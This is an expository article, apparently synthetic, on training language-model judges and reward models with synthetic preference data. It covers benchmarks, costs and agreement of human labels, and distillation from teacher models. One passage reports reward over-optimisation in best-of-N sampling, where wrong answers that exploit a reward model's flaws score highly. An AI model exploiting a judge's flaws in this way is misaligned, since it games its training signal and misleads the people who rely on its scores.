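# Training language-model judges on synthetic data: gains in scale, and the risks of contamination and inherited bias

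## What a language-model judge is and what data trains it

A language-model judge, or LLM-as-a-judge, is a large language model that grades text from other language models. It reads a prompt and one or more answers, then gives a score or picks the better answer, often after writing out its reasoning. In their survey *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trace the motive to the limits of older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text and do badly on open-ended questions. Human graders handle such questions better but are slow and expensive.

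A general-purpose model can judge from written instructions alone, but many developers train a model specially for the task. The training data used to come from people who compared answers and marked the better one, but much of it now comes from other models. Synthetic data means training examples in which a model wrote the prompt, the answers, the label or the reasoning. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. The difference matters because random errors tend to average out as a dataset grows, while systematic errors remain and the judge learns them along with the task.

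### What judges do

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, list three uses for judges. The first is evaluation, where a developer ranks models by the judge's verdicts on their answers. The second is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The third is selection, where a model samples several answers to one question and the judge picks which to return. This is called best-of-N sampling.

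A flaw in the judge does more harm in some of these uses than in others. In evaluation, it distorts the measure of how good a model is. In training and selection, the judge can also favour answers that exploit the flaw. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect of raising the number of sampled answers from 1 to 32. With more samples, a correct answer is more likely to be among them, but so is a wrong answer that the reward model scores highly. On a set of coding problems, many reward models showed this over-optimisation.

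### Kinds of judge

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, while a pairwise judge compares two answers and picks the better one. Li and colleagues add listwise judges, which compare more than two. Pointwise scores are convenient as rewards, and they let a developer rank any number of answers with one call each. Pairwise judging allows a direct comparison, which helps when the answers differ in a single detail, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, with ten answers making 45 pairs.

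Judges also differ in what they produce. A classic reward model outputs only a score. Developers build one by adding a small layer to a language model, which converts the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into that score. A generative judge can still write, so it can produce a rationale, the reasoning that precedes the verdict. Lambert reprints an influential prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark. It instructs the model to compare two answers, explain the comparison briefly, ignore their order and length, and finish with a code for A, B or a tie. A generative judge can also serve as a reward model, and Tan and colleagues see research on judges and reward models converging.

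Lambert argues that most developers do not need to train their own judge unless the task depends on private information, because the leading general models already get extensive training for judging. The case for training one is strongest when a developer wants a small model to run millions of times, or wants control over the judge's standards.

### Anatomy of a training example

The example below adapts a test item from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) in which a right and a wrong answer differ by one word. The wording of the prompt and rationale is illustrative.

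| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | What idea in physics does Schrödinger's cat illustrate? |
| Answer A | Quantum superposition: until someone opens the box, the cat counts as both alive and dead. |
| Answer B | Quantum entanglement: until someone opens the box, the cat counts as both alive and dead. |
| Label | A is better. |
| Rationale | The answers differ only in the term they use. Superposition means that one system is in several states at once, which fits the description of the cat. Entanglement ties the state of one particle to that of another, which is not the main point of the thought experiment. A is correct. |

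A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label, which is enough to train a reward model that only outputs a score. A judge that reasons can also learn from the rationale for the label.

A model can replace a person at four steps in producing this data. It can write the prompt, though many datasets take prompts from real users or exams. It usually writes the answers, even when people supply the labels. It can supply the label, either by judging the pair or by writing a flawed answer on request, so the developer knows in advance which answer is worse. It can also write the rationale. Li and colleagues list projects that used GPT-4 to produce wrong answers, labels or rationales. They also describe a mixed arrangement in which GPT-4 drafted judgments and people checked and revised them.

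"Synthetic" can describe quite different datasets, and "no human labels" rarely means "no human data". For example, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained J1, a family of judges from Meta, on 22,000 preference pairs without asking anyone to compare two answers. But 17,000 of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The other 5,000 came from MATH, a set of competition problems with known solutions. The researchers found wrong answers by checking a model's attempts against those solutions, which are human work and served here in place of human labels. Training started from versions of Llama 3 that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct among the models whose makers used preference training.

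### How a judge learns from its data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs word by word. For a judge, the output is a verdict, or a rationale followed by a verdict. Li and colleagues call SFT the most widely used way to train judges. SFT is limited because its training data includes no examples of outputs to avoid.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on a preferred and a rejected output for the same input. It makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring the change in each output's likelihood against a frozen copy of the starting model. When the model being trained is a judge, the input can be a pair of answers, and the outputs can be two rationales comparing them, one ending in the right verdict and the other in the wrong one.

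In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own rationales during training, and a rule determines the reward. Whitehouse and colleagues gave a reward of 1 when the verdict matched the label and 0 when it did not. Nobody has to write example rationales, but the labels still determine which reasoning the training reinforces.

Score-only reward models usually learn through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It converts the gap between two scores into the probability that the first answer beats the second:

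P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Only the gap counts. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a score of 4.5 has no meaning by itself.

Liu and colleagues report that one existing reward model gave their correct answer about Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48 and the copy with the wrong term 4.47. The gap of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of 0.5025, barely above chance, and a loss of 0.688. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66, which changes the gap to −0.18, lowers the probability to 0.455 and raises the loss to 0.787. If training widened the gap to 3 in favour of the correct answer, the probability would be 0.953 and the loss 0.049.

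The same formula shows why label errors matter. Suppose the reward model already ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 3, but a teacher model (the model whose verdicts serve as labels) has marked the wrong answer as better. The loss is then 3.049, and training on the pair changes the scores about twenty times as much as it would with the correct label. A correctly labeled pair that the reward model has yet to learn can produce the same loss. Other pairs will mostly cancel out scattered mistakes, but the errors add up if the teacher makes the same mistake every time.

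### How researchers test judges

Researchers test a judge on answers whose ranking they already have, and the main benchmarks differ most in where that ranking comes from.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. The human-preference part consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. For the correctness part, the researchers took 2,555 prompts from five existing benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt from a single model and graded them with each benchmark's own checks, such as unit tests for code. Judges then compare pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The two parts measure different things, because voters may respond to tone and layout as well as correctness.

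JudgeBench tests judges only on correctness. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. This gave 350 pairs of answers, with both answers in each pair written by GPT-4o, so writing style does little to reveal which one is correct. However, the test may be unusually hard for GPT-4o itself. Some later work, such as *BiasScope* (2026), adds 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a total of 620, so two JudgeBench scores do not always refer to the same test.

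Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench, an older and broader benchmark, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. It has 2,985 sets of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Most of the data came from existing datasets, and people verified the labels. Some pairs set correct code against code with bugs. In others, the chosen answer comes from a much stronger model than the rejected one, such as GPT-4 Turbo against the small model Alpaca. Liu and colleagues object to this design because a reward model can score well by recognising the stronger model's style.

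RM-Bench has GPT-4o write nearly all the right and wrong answers, each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard accuracy" is accuracy on the comparisons where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The labels come from unit tests for code, answer keys for mathematics, and human checks of planted factual errors for chat. For safety, they depend on whether the prompt deserved a refusal.

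*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by setting one right answer against three wrong ones in most of its 1,865 cases. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. The labels are partly synthetic. In the factuality section, an answer is labelled accurate or inaccurate when two language models independently agree on it, and people only spot-check the labels. Other sections rely on programs, majority votes or manual review. A separate section, Ties, has several right answers per question. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves this section out, so reported scores may not all cover the same sections.

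None of these scores guarantees a useful reward model. Frick and colleagues found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model built from a different base model than the one being trained can do poorly in RLHF, regardless of its benchmark score.

The standard measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge picks the answer with the better label. Guessing yields 50% with two answers and 25% with four. For pairwise judges, accuracy can hide position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. If the order is random, a judge that always picks the first answer scores about 50%, the same as one that guesses.

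Position-consistent accuracy is stricter because it counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero, and one that guesses at random each time scores 25%. Tan and colleagues use a slightly more lenient version that also accepts one correct verdict plus one tie. Whitehouse and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general model, on JudgeBench. It was right on 67.4% of pairs in one order and 42.3% in the other, but on only 32.3% in both. Their paper reports position-consistent accuracy for JudgeBench and single-order accuracy for PPE, RewardBench and RM-Bench, so the JudgeBench scores are not directly comparable with the others. A pointwise judge avoids order effects because it never sees the two answers together, but it can give both the same score. The same Llama model, used pointwise, gave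 tied scores or no clear ranking on about a quarter of the PPE correctness pairs.

### Four ways the data can mislead

Inherited bias is a systematic preference, such as one for long answers, that a judge picks up from its teacher's verdicts or its base model. A shortcut is a surface feature that happens to separate good answers from bad ones in the training pairs, and the judge learns it instead of quality. Benchmark contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in the training data and inflate the judge's score on the benchmark. Preference leakage occurs when a judge gives inflated scores to a model trained on data from a generator related to that judge.

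## What human preference labels cost and how often annotators disagree

Developers turned to synthetic preference labels because people take minutes to compare two answers and often disagree about which is better. Collecting more labels can correct disagreement caused by careless mistakes, but not disagreement caused by differences of taste.

### Prices and times

For *HREF*, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hired 16 native English speakers with university degrees through the recruitment site Prolific and paid them $16 an hour. Each first had to judge at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. A comparison took about 180 seconds on average, so one judgment cost $0.80. Four people judged each pair, so each pair cost $3.20.

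At that rate, one label for each of 10,000 pairs would cost $8,000 and take 500 hours. Four labels per pair would cost $32,000 and take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. These estimates exclude platform fees, recruitment and checking.

Other studies report similar times. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, paid annotators $10 an hour to score single answers in Korean. Each score took about 150 seconds and so cost about $0.42. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had experts with master's degrees compare pairs of short answers, which took about two minutes per pair.

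Quality control adds to the price. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that the chip maker NVIDIA built with about 1,000 annotators from the labelling company Scale AI. It contains 10,681 prompts with two answers each. At least three people rated every answer, and two more joined when the first three differed widely. Human reviewers checked each annotation at least twice, and the company and the researchers discarded about half of all annotations. This doubles the price of each remaining label, to $1.60 at HREF's rate, excluding the reviewers' pay.

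Labels for specialist subjects cost even more. The HelpSteer2 team removed prompts containing code because its annotators lacked the expertise to judge them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 6,400 annotators for a larger successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code and fluency for languages other than English. Three labels for each of the 40,476 samples would cost about $97,000 at HREF's rate, and specialists usually charge more. If a programmer charged $60 an hour and spent ten minutes testing two pieces of code, each label would cost $10, and labels for 10,000 pairs would cost $100,000. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, although these companies had the strongest models.

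*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) estimates that labels from a language model cost between a hundredth and a thousandth as much as human labels. At HREF's $0.80 per human label, 10,000 model labels would cost $8 to $80. The estimate comes from a task in which the model answered with a single digit, so a judge that writes a long rationale for each pair would cost more.

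### How often annotators agree

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, reports that human agreement usually ranged from 60% to 75% in earlier work. It cites, among other papers, the 2022 report on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. Newer figures vary with the task, the annotators and the answer options.

| Study | Who judged what | Agreement |
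|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Four screened graduates per pair, ties allowed | 67.0% of judgments matched the majority of the other three |
| Jin and colleagues | Three PhD students, 300 pairs of Chinese answers, ties allowed | 76.7% to 80.0% between any two students |
| Son and colleagues | Two annotators per Korean answer, scores from 1 to 5 | 52.2% identical, 30.7% one point apart, 17.1% two or more points apart |
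| Nahum and colleagues | Two experts, 222 disputed cases of whether a text fits its source | 75.7% before discussion |
| Nahum and colleagues | Three crowd workers per case, 400 cases of the same task | 60.5% |

Agreement is higher where people can check the answer. In HREF, agreement ranged from 59.5% for open questions to 74.3% for reasoning over numerical data. The Korean annotators had a scoring rubric, a sample answer that would earn five points and half an hour of training, yet they gave different scores almost half the time. They agreed most often on the worst answers and least often on the best. If that pattern holds elsewhere, labelling becomes harder as models improve, because more comparisons involve two good answers.

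Raw percentages also include agreement by luck. Two people who guess between two equally likely options agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-annotator agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With two equally common options, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. The crowd workers in the table agreed 60.5% of the time, but their kappa, calculated with a version for several annotators, was 0.07. They chose some labels so much more often than others that chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. For graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two labels are.

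### How ties and filtering raise the figures

Studies that leave out ties report higher agreement. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs and can choose the first answer, the second or a tie. They pick the same winner 48 times, pick opposite winners 12 times and both call a tie 10 times. In the other 30 cases, one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. They agree on 58 of the 100 pairs. If a researcher drops every pair that either annotator called a tie, the annotators agree on 48 of the remaining 60, or 80%. Both figures come from the same judgments, but the second leaves out most of the close cases.

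How often people call a tie is partly a personal habit. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found that one annotator never called a tie while another did so for 25.7% of pairs. Annotators who called more ties also agreed less with the consensus. Scoring habits varied too, with some annotators giving the highest or lowest score to 10% of items and others to 81%. Comparing pairs produced more consistent rankings than scoring items one at a time.

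Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, show how much filtering can change measured agreement between annotators. They asked three to five annotators to compare the two answers to each HelpSteer2 prompt on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no option for a tie, though annotators could reject both answers. Before filtering, the labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489.

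The researchers then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were more than two points apart. Kappa rose to 0.843. Finally, they dropped the 22% of pairs whose average label rounded to zero, such as one labeled −1, −1 and 1. This raised kappa to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

Filtering of this kind can make training data cleaner, but it selects labels because they agree, so agreement measured afterwards does not reflect how well people agreed before filtering. The kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference has the same limitation, because it comes from labels that Wang and colleagues had filtered in a similar way.

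### What an agreement rate implies about errors

If every pair has one right label, an agreement rate gives an estimate of how often annotators are wrong. Suppose two annotators each choose the right label with probability p and make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and taking the solution above one half, gives:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

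An agreement rate of 73%, near the top of the range for earlier work, gives a probability p of about 0.84 that an annotator labels a pair correctly. Each annotator would then mislabel about one pair in six. At 60% agreement p is 0.72, and at 80% it is 0.89.

Under these assumptions, extra labels make the results much more accurate. With a p of 0.84, a majority vote of three annotators is right about 93% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 97%. A developer could instead buy two labels per pair and keep only the pairs on which they match. This would discard 27% of the pairs, but only about 3.6% of the remaining labels would be wrong.

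Both assumptions can fail. Annotators may share a bias, in which case they make the same mistakes and a majority vote confirms them. Some pairs may also have no right label. If annotators never made mistakes but 54% of the pairs were matters of taste on which people split evenly, they would agree on the other 46% and on half of the 54%, which again gives 73%. The agreement rate alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which every annotator mislabels a sixth of the pairs.

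### Careless mistakes and differences of taste

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides annotator disagreement into noise and signal. Noise comes from faults such as inattention and unclear guidelines, and researchers can reduce it by fixing the procedure. Signal arises when a task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and the paper argues that researchers should record and analyse it.

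Careless mistakes are common even in published datasets. Nahum and colleagues examined samples from four datasets that record whether a text is factually consistent with its source. Several language models relabelled the samples. Where the models' combined label differed from the original, two of the researchers reviewed the case without seeing either label. They found that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The true share could be higher, because they did not review cases where the two labels matched.

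The two reviewers agreed on 75.7% of the disputed cases at first and on 93.2% after discussing them. They therefore resolved most of their disagreements by talking, as one would expect for a question with a factual answer.

Some of the Korean disagreements also seem to come from carelessness. Son and colleagues traced many of the large gaps to annotators who gave several answers the same score after reading them very briefly, or who spent more than 1,000 seconds on one answer.

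To test whether annotators notice mistakes, Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions, including one that recommended ten cups of coffee a day against stress. They converted the annotators' verdicts into Elo ratings, where a higher number means more wins. Crowd workers rated long answers with several major factual errors at 1025 and correct answers half as long at 970. Experts rated them at 892 and 1029, respectively. Agreement between crowd workers and experts was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.08. The crowd workers all had strong records on the platform, so a good record did not guarantee careful reading. A majority vote would preserve the crowd workers' shared preference for length.

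Differences of taste seem to explain more of the disagreement about ordinary chatbot answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four labels each. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators preferred different answers, unless everyone had at most a slight preference. By this definition, 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref diverged.

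The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find why annotators disagreed. A pair could have more than one cause. The most common was the length of the answers, which contributed to disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made the better gift. One answer discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Vague prompts, where both answers were based on sensible interpretations, were a cause in about a fifth of each sample. Errors in the answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, were a cause in 14% and 24% of the samples, respectively. These shares are approximate because the researchers agreed only moderately with each other about the causes.

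Standard reward models do not preserve information about annotator disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that these models preferred one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority vote. Language-model judges also picked a winner when people were split, and so penalised models that asked for clarification of a vague prompt. To capture disagreement, the researchers trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, which made disputed pairs easier to identify.

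If four people split evenly over the necklace answers, a developer can see the disagreement and either drop the pair or train on both views. A single synthetic label from a teacher model hides such differences of taste, so the judge learns the teacher's preference as if everyone shared it.

Asking several models may not reveal the split either. On the 300 pairs that the PhD students judged, Jin and colleagues found that six language models mostly agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 77% to 80%. Part of the gap may come from ties, because the students could choose a tie directly, while the models' preferences came from comparing scores. The models also agreed with one student 83% to 90% of the time but with another only 74% to 80%. Three students are too few to show whose preferences the models represent, but the result suggests that replacing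 people with models can favour some people's judgments over others'.

Human labels also depend on the annotation guidelines. HelpSteer3-Preference told its code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model that Wang and colleagues trained only on those labels picked the correct program in 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs, little better than guessing. The annotators may still have followed their instructions well, since JudgeBench tests only whether the code is correct.

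### Why labels go stale

A preference label records which of two particular answers is better. As models improve, they stop making the mistakes that decided many older comparisons, so a judge has to rank answers that differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues argue that older preference datasets need updating for this reason.

The average coherence rating rose from 3.30 out of 4 in HelpSteer to 3.64 in its successor, HelpSteer2, which left less room for coherence to separate good answers from bad ones. The correlation between coherence and overall helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, while that between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Answers also became three times as long, so annotators had more to read.

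Measuring how much stale data harms a judge is harder. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 did much better on RewardBench than versions trained on older human datasets, but the datasets also differed in how carefully people labelled them. HelpSteer, for example, had only one annotator per answer.

Updating a human-labeled dataset means generating new answers and paying people to compare them. The answers in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and by late 2026 those models were more than two years old. A developer who uses synthetic labels can repeat the process with newer models at much lower cost. Relabeling the old answers with a newer model would not be enough, because the judge would still train only on the kinds of mistake that older models made.

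### Annotators who use language models

Human labels may also be partly synthetic. Nahum and colleagues cite 2023 research that found crowd workers increasingly relied on language models to do their tasks. An annotator paid per task has an incentive to paste two answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The developer then pays the human rate for a synthetic label that carries any bias the chatbot has, and does not know which model produced it.

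HelpSteer3-Preference allowed annotators to search the internet but prohibited language-model tools, and asked for a short written reason for each choice. These rules may discourage annotators from using chatbots, but they do not show how many people complied, and a chatbot can also write the reason.

If some annotators copy their verdicts from language models, quality control based on agreement could make the problem worse. Many projects remove annotators who often disagree with the rest and keep the labels that are most alike. Since language models tend to agree with each other, annotators who copied from them could look unusually reliable. A high agreement rate would then partly reflect the models' consistency, and filtering would remove some of the people who had made their own judgments.

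Even without such copying, the HelpSteer datasets are partly synthetic, since models wrote about 94% of the answers in HelpSteer2 and all of those in HelpSteer3-Preference.

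## Copying the verdicts of a stronger model

The simplest way to get synthetic labels is to ask a strong model for its verdicts and train a smaller model to reproduce them. Researchers call this distillation, the strong model the teacher, and the smaller one the student. In 2023 the usual teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) put the cost of evaluating four sizes of a model on 1,000 test items with GPT-4 at more than $2,000. They also objected that OpenAI could change GPT-4 without notice, which made evaluations hard to repeat. A student that runs on the developer's own machines avoids both problems.

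### The steps

Distillation starts with a set of prompts. Several models answer each one, so the student can learn from a range of good and bad answers. The teacher reads each answer, or pair of answers, along with instructions and often a rubric that describes what an answer must do to earn each score. It returns a score or a preference, usually with a rationale. The developer filters these outputs, for example by removing verdicts that change when the two answers swap places, and then trains the student on the rest with supervised fine-tuning.

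That last step treats the verdict as just more text to imitate. The training loss has one term for each token, the word or piece of a word that the model writes at each step:

loss = −Σ log P(token | input, earlier tokens)

If a rationale has 150 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict supplies only one of the 151 terms in the loss. The student can lower its loss a good deal by copying the teacher's phrasing while still choosing the wrong winner. To strengthen the signal from the verdict, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues removed the rationale from 40% of the training examples for one judge and 60% for another (*Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, 2025).

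### Prometheus as a worked example

Kim and colleagues first wrote 50 rubrics. Each describes a quality, such as whether a reply is formal enough to send to one's boss, and explains what earns each score from 1 to 5. They showed GPT-4 four rubrics at a time and asked for new ones until they had 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 prompts for each rubric, 20,000 in all, and for each prompt a reference answer that would deserve a 5.

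GPT-4 then received a target score and wrote an answer that would earn it, rather than scoring an existing answer. It also wrote feedback to justify the score. Five answers per prompt gave 100,000 examples, with 20,000 at each score so that the student would not learn to favour any one score. The researchers also tried to keep answer length similar across scores so that the student could not guess the score from the length.

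The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Llama-2-Chat, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each version to take the prompt, the answer, the rubric and the reference answer, and to write feedback followed by a score.

On 45 test items, each with its own rubric, the larger Prometheus model's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, against 0.882 for GPT-4, where 1 is a perfect match. The items included no code or mathematics, and 45 are too few to tell the two judges apart. Larger tests by Kim and colleagues gave mixed results. On answers generated for new rubrics by the same procedure as the training data, Prometheus had a correlation of 0.860 with the target scores, against 0.743 for GPT-4. Prometheus was trained on 100,000 answers that GPT-4 wrote to match a given score, while GPT-4 had no such training in recognising them.

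On three outside benchmarks, where the answers came from ordinary chatbots, Prometheus's scores correlated with GPT-4's at about 0.47, up from between −0.02 and 0.27 for the untrained Llama model it started from. When GPT-4 scored the same answers several times, its own scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.95. When choosing between two answers, Prometheus matched people's choices in 57.7% of cases from MT-Bench, compared with 52.3% for untrained Llama and 63.9% for GPT-4.

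In further experiments with the smaller version, removing parts of the data lowered its correlation with the target scores on new rubrics from 0.847 to 0.745 without rubrics, 0.673 without feedback and 0.626 without reference answers. With a reference answer, the judge can compare two texts instead of solving the problem itself. But users get the best results only if they can supply a good answer to every prompt.

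### Other early judges

*PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) came out a few months before Prometheus and used a weaker teacher, GPT-3.5. The researchers took prompts from a public set of 52,000 and collected pairs of answers from five small models. For each pair, GPT-3.5 named a winner or a tie, gave a short reason and wrote a reference answer. The researchers removed pairs on which its verdict changed when the answers were swapped, leaving 300,000 examples. This filter doesn't remove mistakes that GPT-3.5 makes in both orders.

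For *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) again used GPT-4 as the teacher, with 100,000 training prompts and answers from 11 models. To counter position bias, they added copies of the training examples with the two answers swapped. JudgeLM gives its scores before its reasons, so a user can stop it once the scores appear, but the reasons cannot improve the scores. The smallest version judged 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight graphics processors.

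Zhu and colleagues also found that a judge did badly when it was trained with reference answers and then used without them, or the reverse. This was an early sign of a problem that later critics took up. Zhu's team responded by mixing both kinds of example in the training data.

Auto-J, also from 2023, was a single 13-billion-parameter model that could compare two answers or score one, and could also write critiques. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) lists Auto-J's labels as human, taken from existing preference datasets. Prometheus 2 (2024) added pairwise comparison to Prometheus's scoring by merging the weights of two models, one trained on each task. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, its larger version had an average correlation of 0.53 with human scores on two chat benchmarks, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4o.

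### Judges with newer teachers

*Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLLUX, a Russian-language benchmark with two judges. Experts wrote 2,100 prompts and scored seven models' answers one criterion at a time, mostly on a scale from 0 to 2. The scoring took about 24,400 hours and cost $262,000. A human training set of similar size would have cost as much again, so the researchers used the expert data only for testing and had models produce the training data.

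Three models wrote 78,000 prompts, and the researchers kept 26,000 after removing duplicates and texts with too many non-Russian words. Fifteen open models answered these prompts, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored the answers and explained each score. The researchers then trained student models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

They tested the students on types of task and criteria absent from the training data. The larger student's scores had a rank correlation of 0.627 with the experts' scores, close to its teacher's 0.647. The smaller student reached 0.619, and GPT-4o reached 0.674. M-Prometheus, a multilingual judge with 14 billion parameters, reached only 0.019. The language, the criteria and the scoring scale may each have contributed to its low correlation.

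FARE, a pair of judges from the software company Salesforce, copies verdicts but hardly any of a teacher's reasoning. Xu and colleagues assembled 2.5 million examples of five tasks: choosing between two answers, finding errors in the steps of a solution, checking an answer against a reference, checking it without one, and giving a score. About 1.4 million came from existing datasets that people or strong models had labelled. The researchers produced the rest from questions with known answers and from correct outputs in which they planted errors.

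For the rationales, Xu and colleagues used rejection sampling, which means sampling several outputs and keeping only those that pass a test. The student wrote four judgments of each example, and they trained it on one chosen at random from those that reached the labelled verdict. If none did, they dropped the example. They then repeated the process on a new batch with the updated student. They argue that a teacher's rationales differ from what the student would write, and that this mismatch can harm training. Only the smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, was first trained on some outputs from another model.

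The larger judge, with 20 billion parameters, achieved 64.3% position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench, higher than several specialised judges with 70 billion parameters. GPT-5, a leading general model at the time, scored 84.9%.

### What passes from teacher to student

Student models copy verdicts well when the test resembles the training data. JudgeLM matched GPT-4's verdicts more than 90% of the time on its own benchmark. Student models can also learn to apply rubrics, but only if they train on a wide variety of them. Kim and colleagues trained a version of Llama on just 12 broad rubrics. On new rubrics, its scores had a correlation of 0.454 with the target scores, compared with 0.450 for the same model without this training and 0.860 for Prometheus.

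Knowledge is harder to pass on, because a rationale that points out a wrong date shows the student how to word such an objection but not how to check the next date. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which JudgeLM misjudged an answer because it lacked the relevant facts. Reference answers can fill such gaps for teachers too. GPT-4 changed its scores and judgments on most of Zhu and colleagues' examples when it was given a reference answer.

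The student also learns the teacher's errors, since the training loss rewards copying a wrong verdict as much as copying a right one. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, gave the middle score too often when it labelled the POLLUX training data.

### When a student can beat its teacher

Agreement with the teacher cannot show that a student is more accurate than the teacher. Suppose a teacher mislabels 20% of pairs at random. A student that learned the true rule would always be right but would match only 80% of the teacher's labels. If the teacher instead makes systematic errors, such as choosing wrong answers that sound confident, the student can learn to make the same errors, and so agree with the teacher more often while being wrong more often. Researchers need human labels or known solutions to tell these cases apart.

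A student judge can outperform its teacher if it is built on a stronger base model. On 999 pairs with human labels, the teacher, GPT-3.5, was right 63.0% of the time. The PandaLM student with 7 billion parameters reached 59.3%, and one with 70 billion reached 66.9%. Wang and colleagues point out that the larger student also beat GPT-4, but the margin was only four pairs. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers had removed pairs on which the annotators differed widely.

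Another approach is to add labels that do not come from the teacher. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained a judge called RISE-Judge on pairs that already had labels. GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept its rationales only if both verdicts matched the label. In a second stage, they used the pairs that GPT-4o had failed. The student wrote six judgments of each pair, and the researchers trained it on the correct and incorrect ones with direct preference optimisation.

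On RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 86.7%. The student scored 87.7% after copying GPT-4o's rationales and 92.7% after the second stage. The ordinary chat version of the same base model scored 87.0% with no judge training, so copying alone achieved little. Most of the gain came from the second stage, which used labels GPT-4o had failed to reproduce, though it also used a different training method.

RISE-Judge's lead over its teacher, GPT-4o, did not carry over to most other benchmarks. Xu and colleagues compared the two on five, and RISE-Judge trailed on four. On the correctness part of PPE, for example, it scored 63.5% against GPT-4o's 68.9%.

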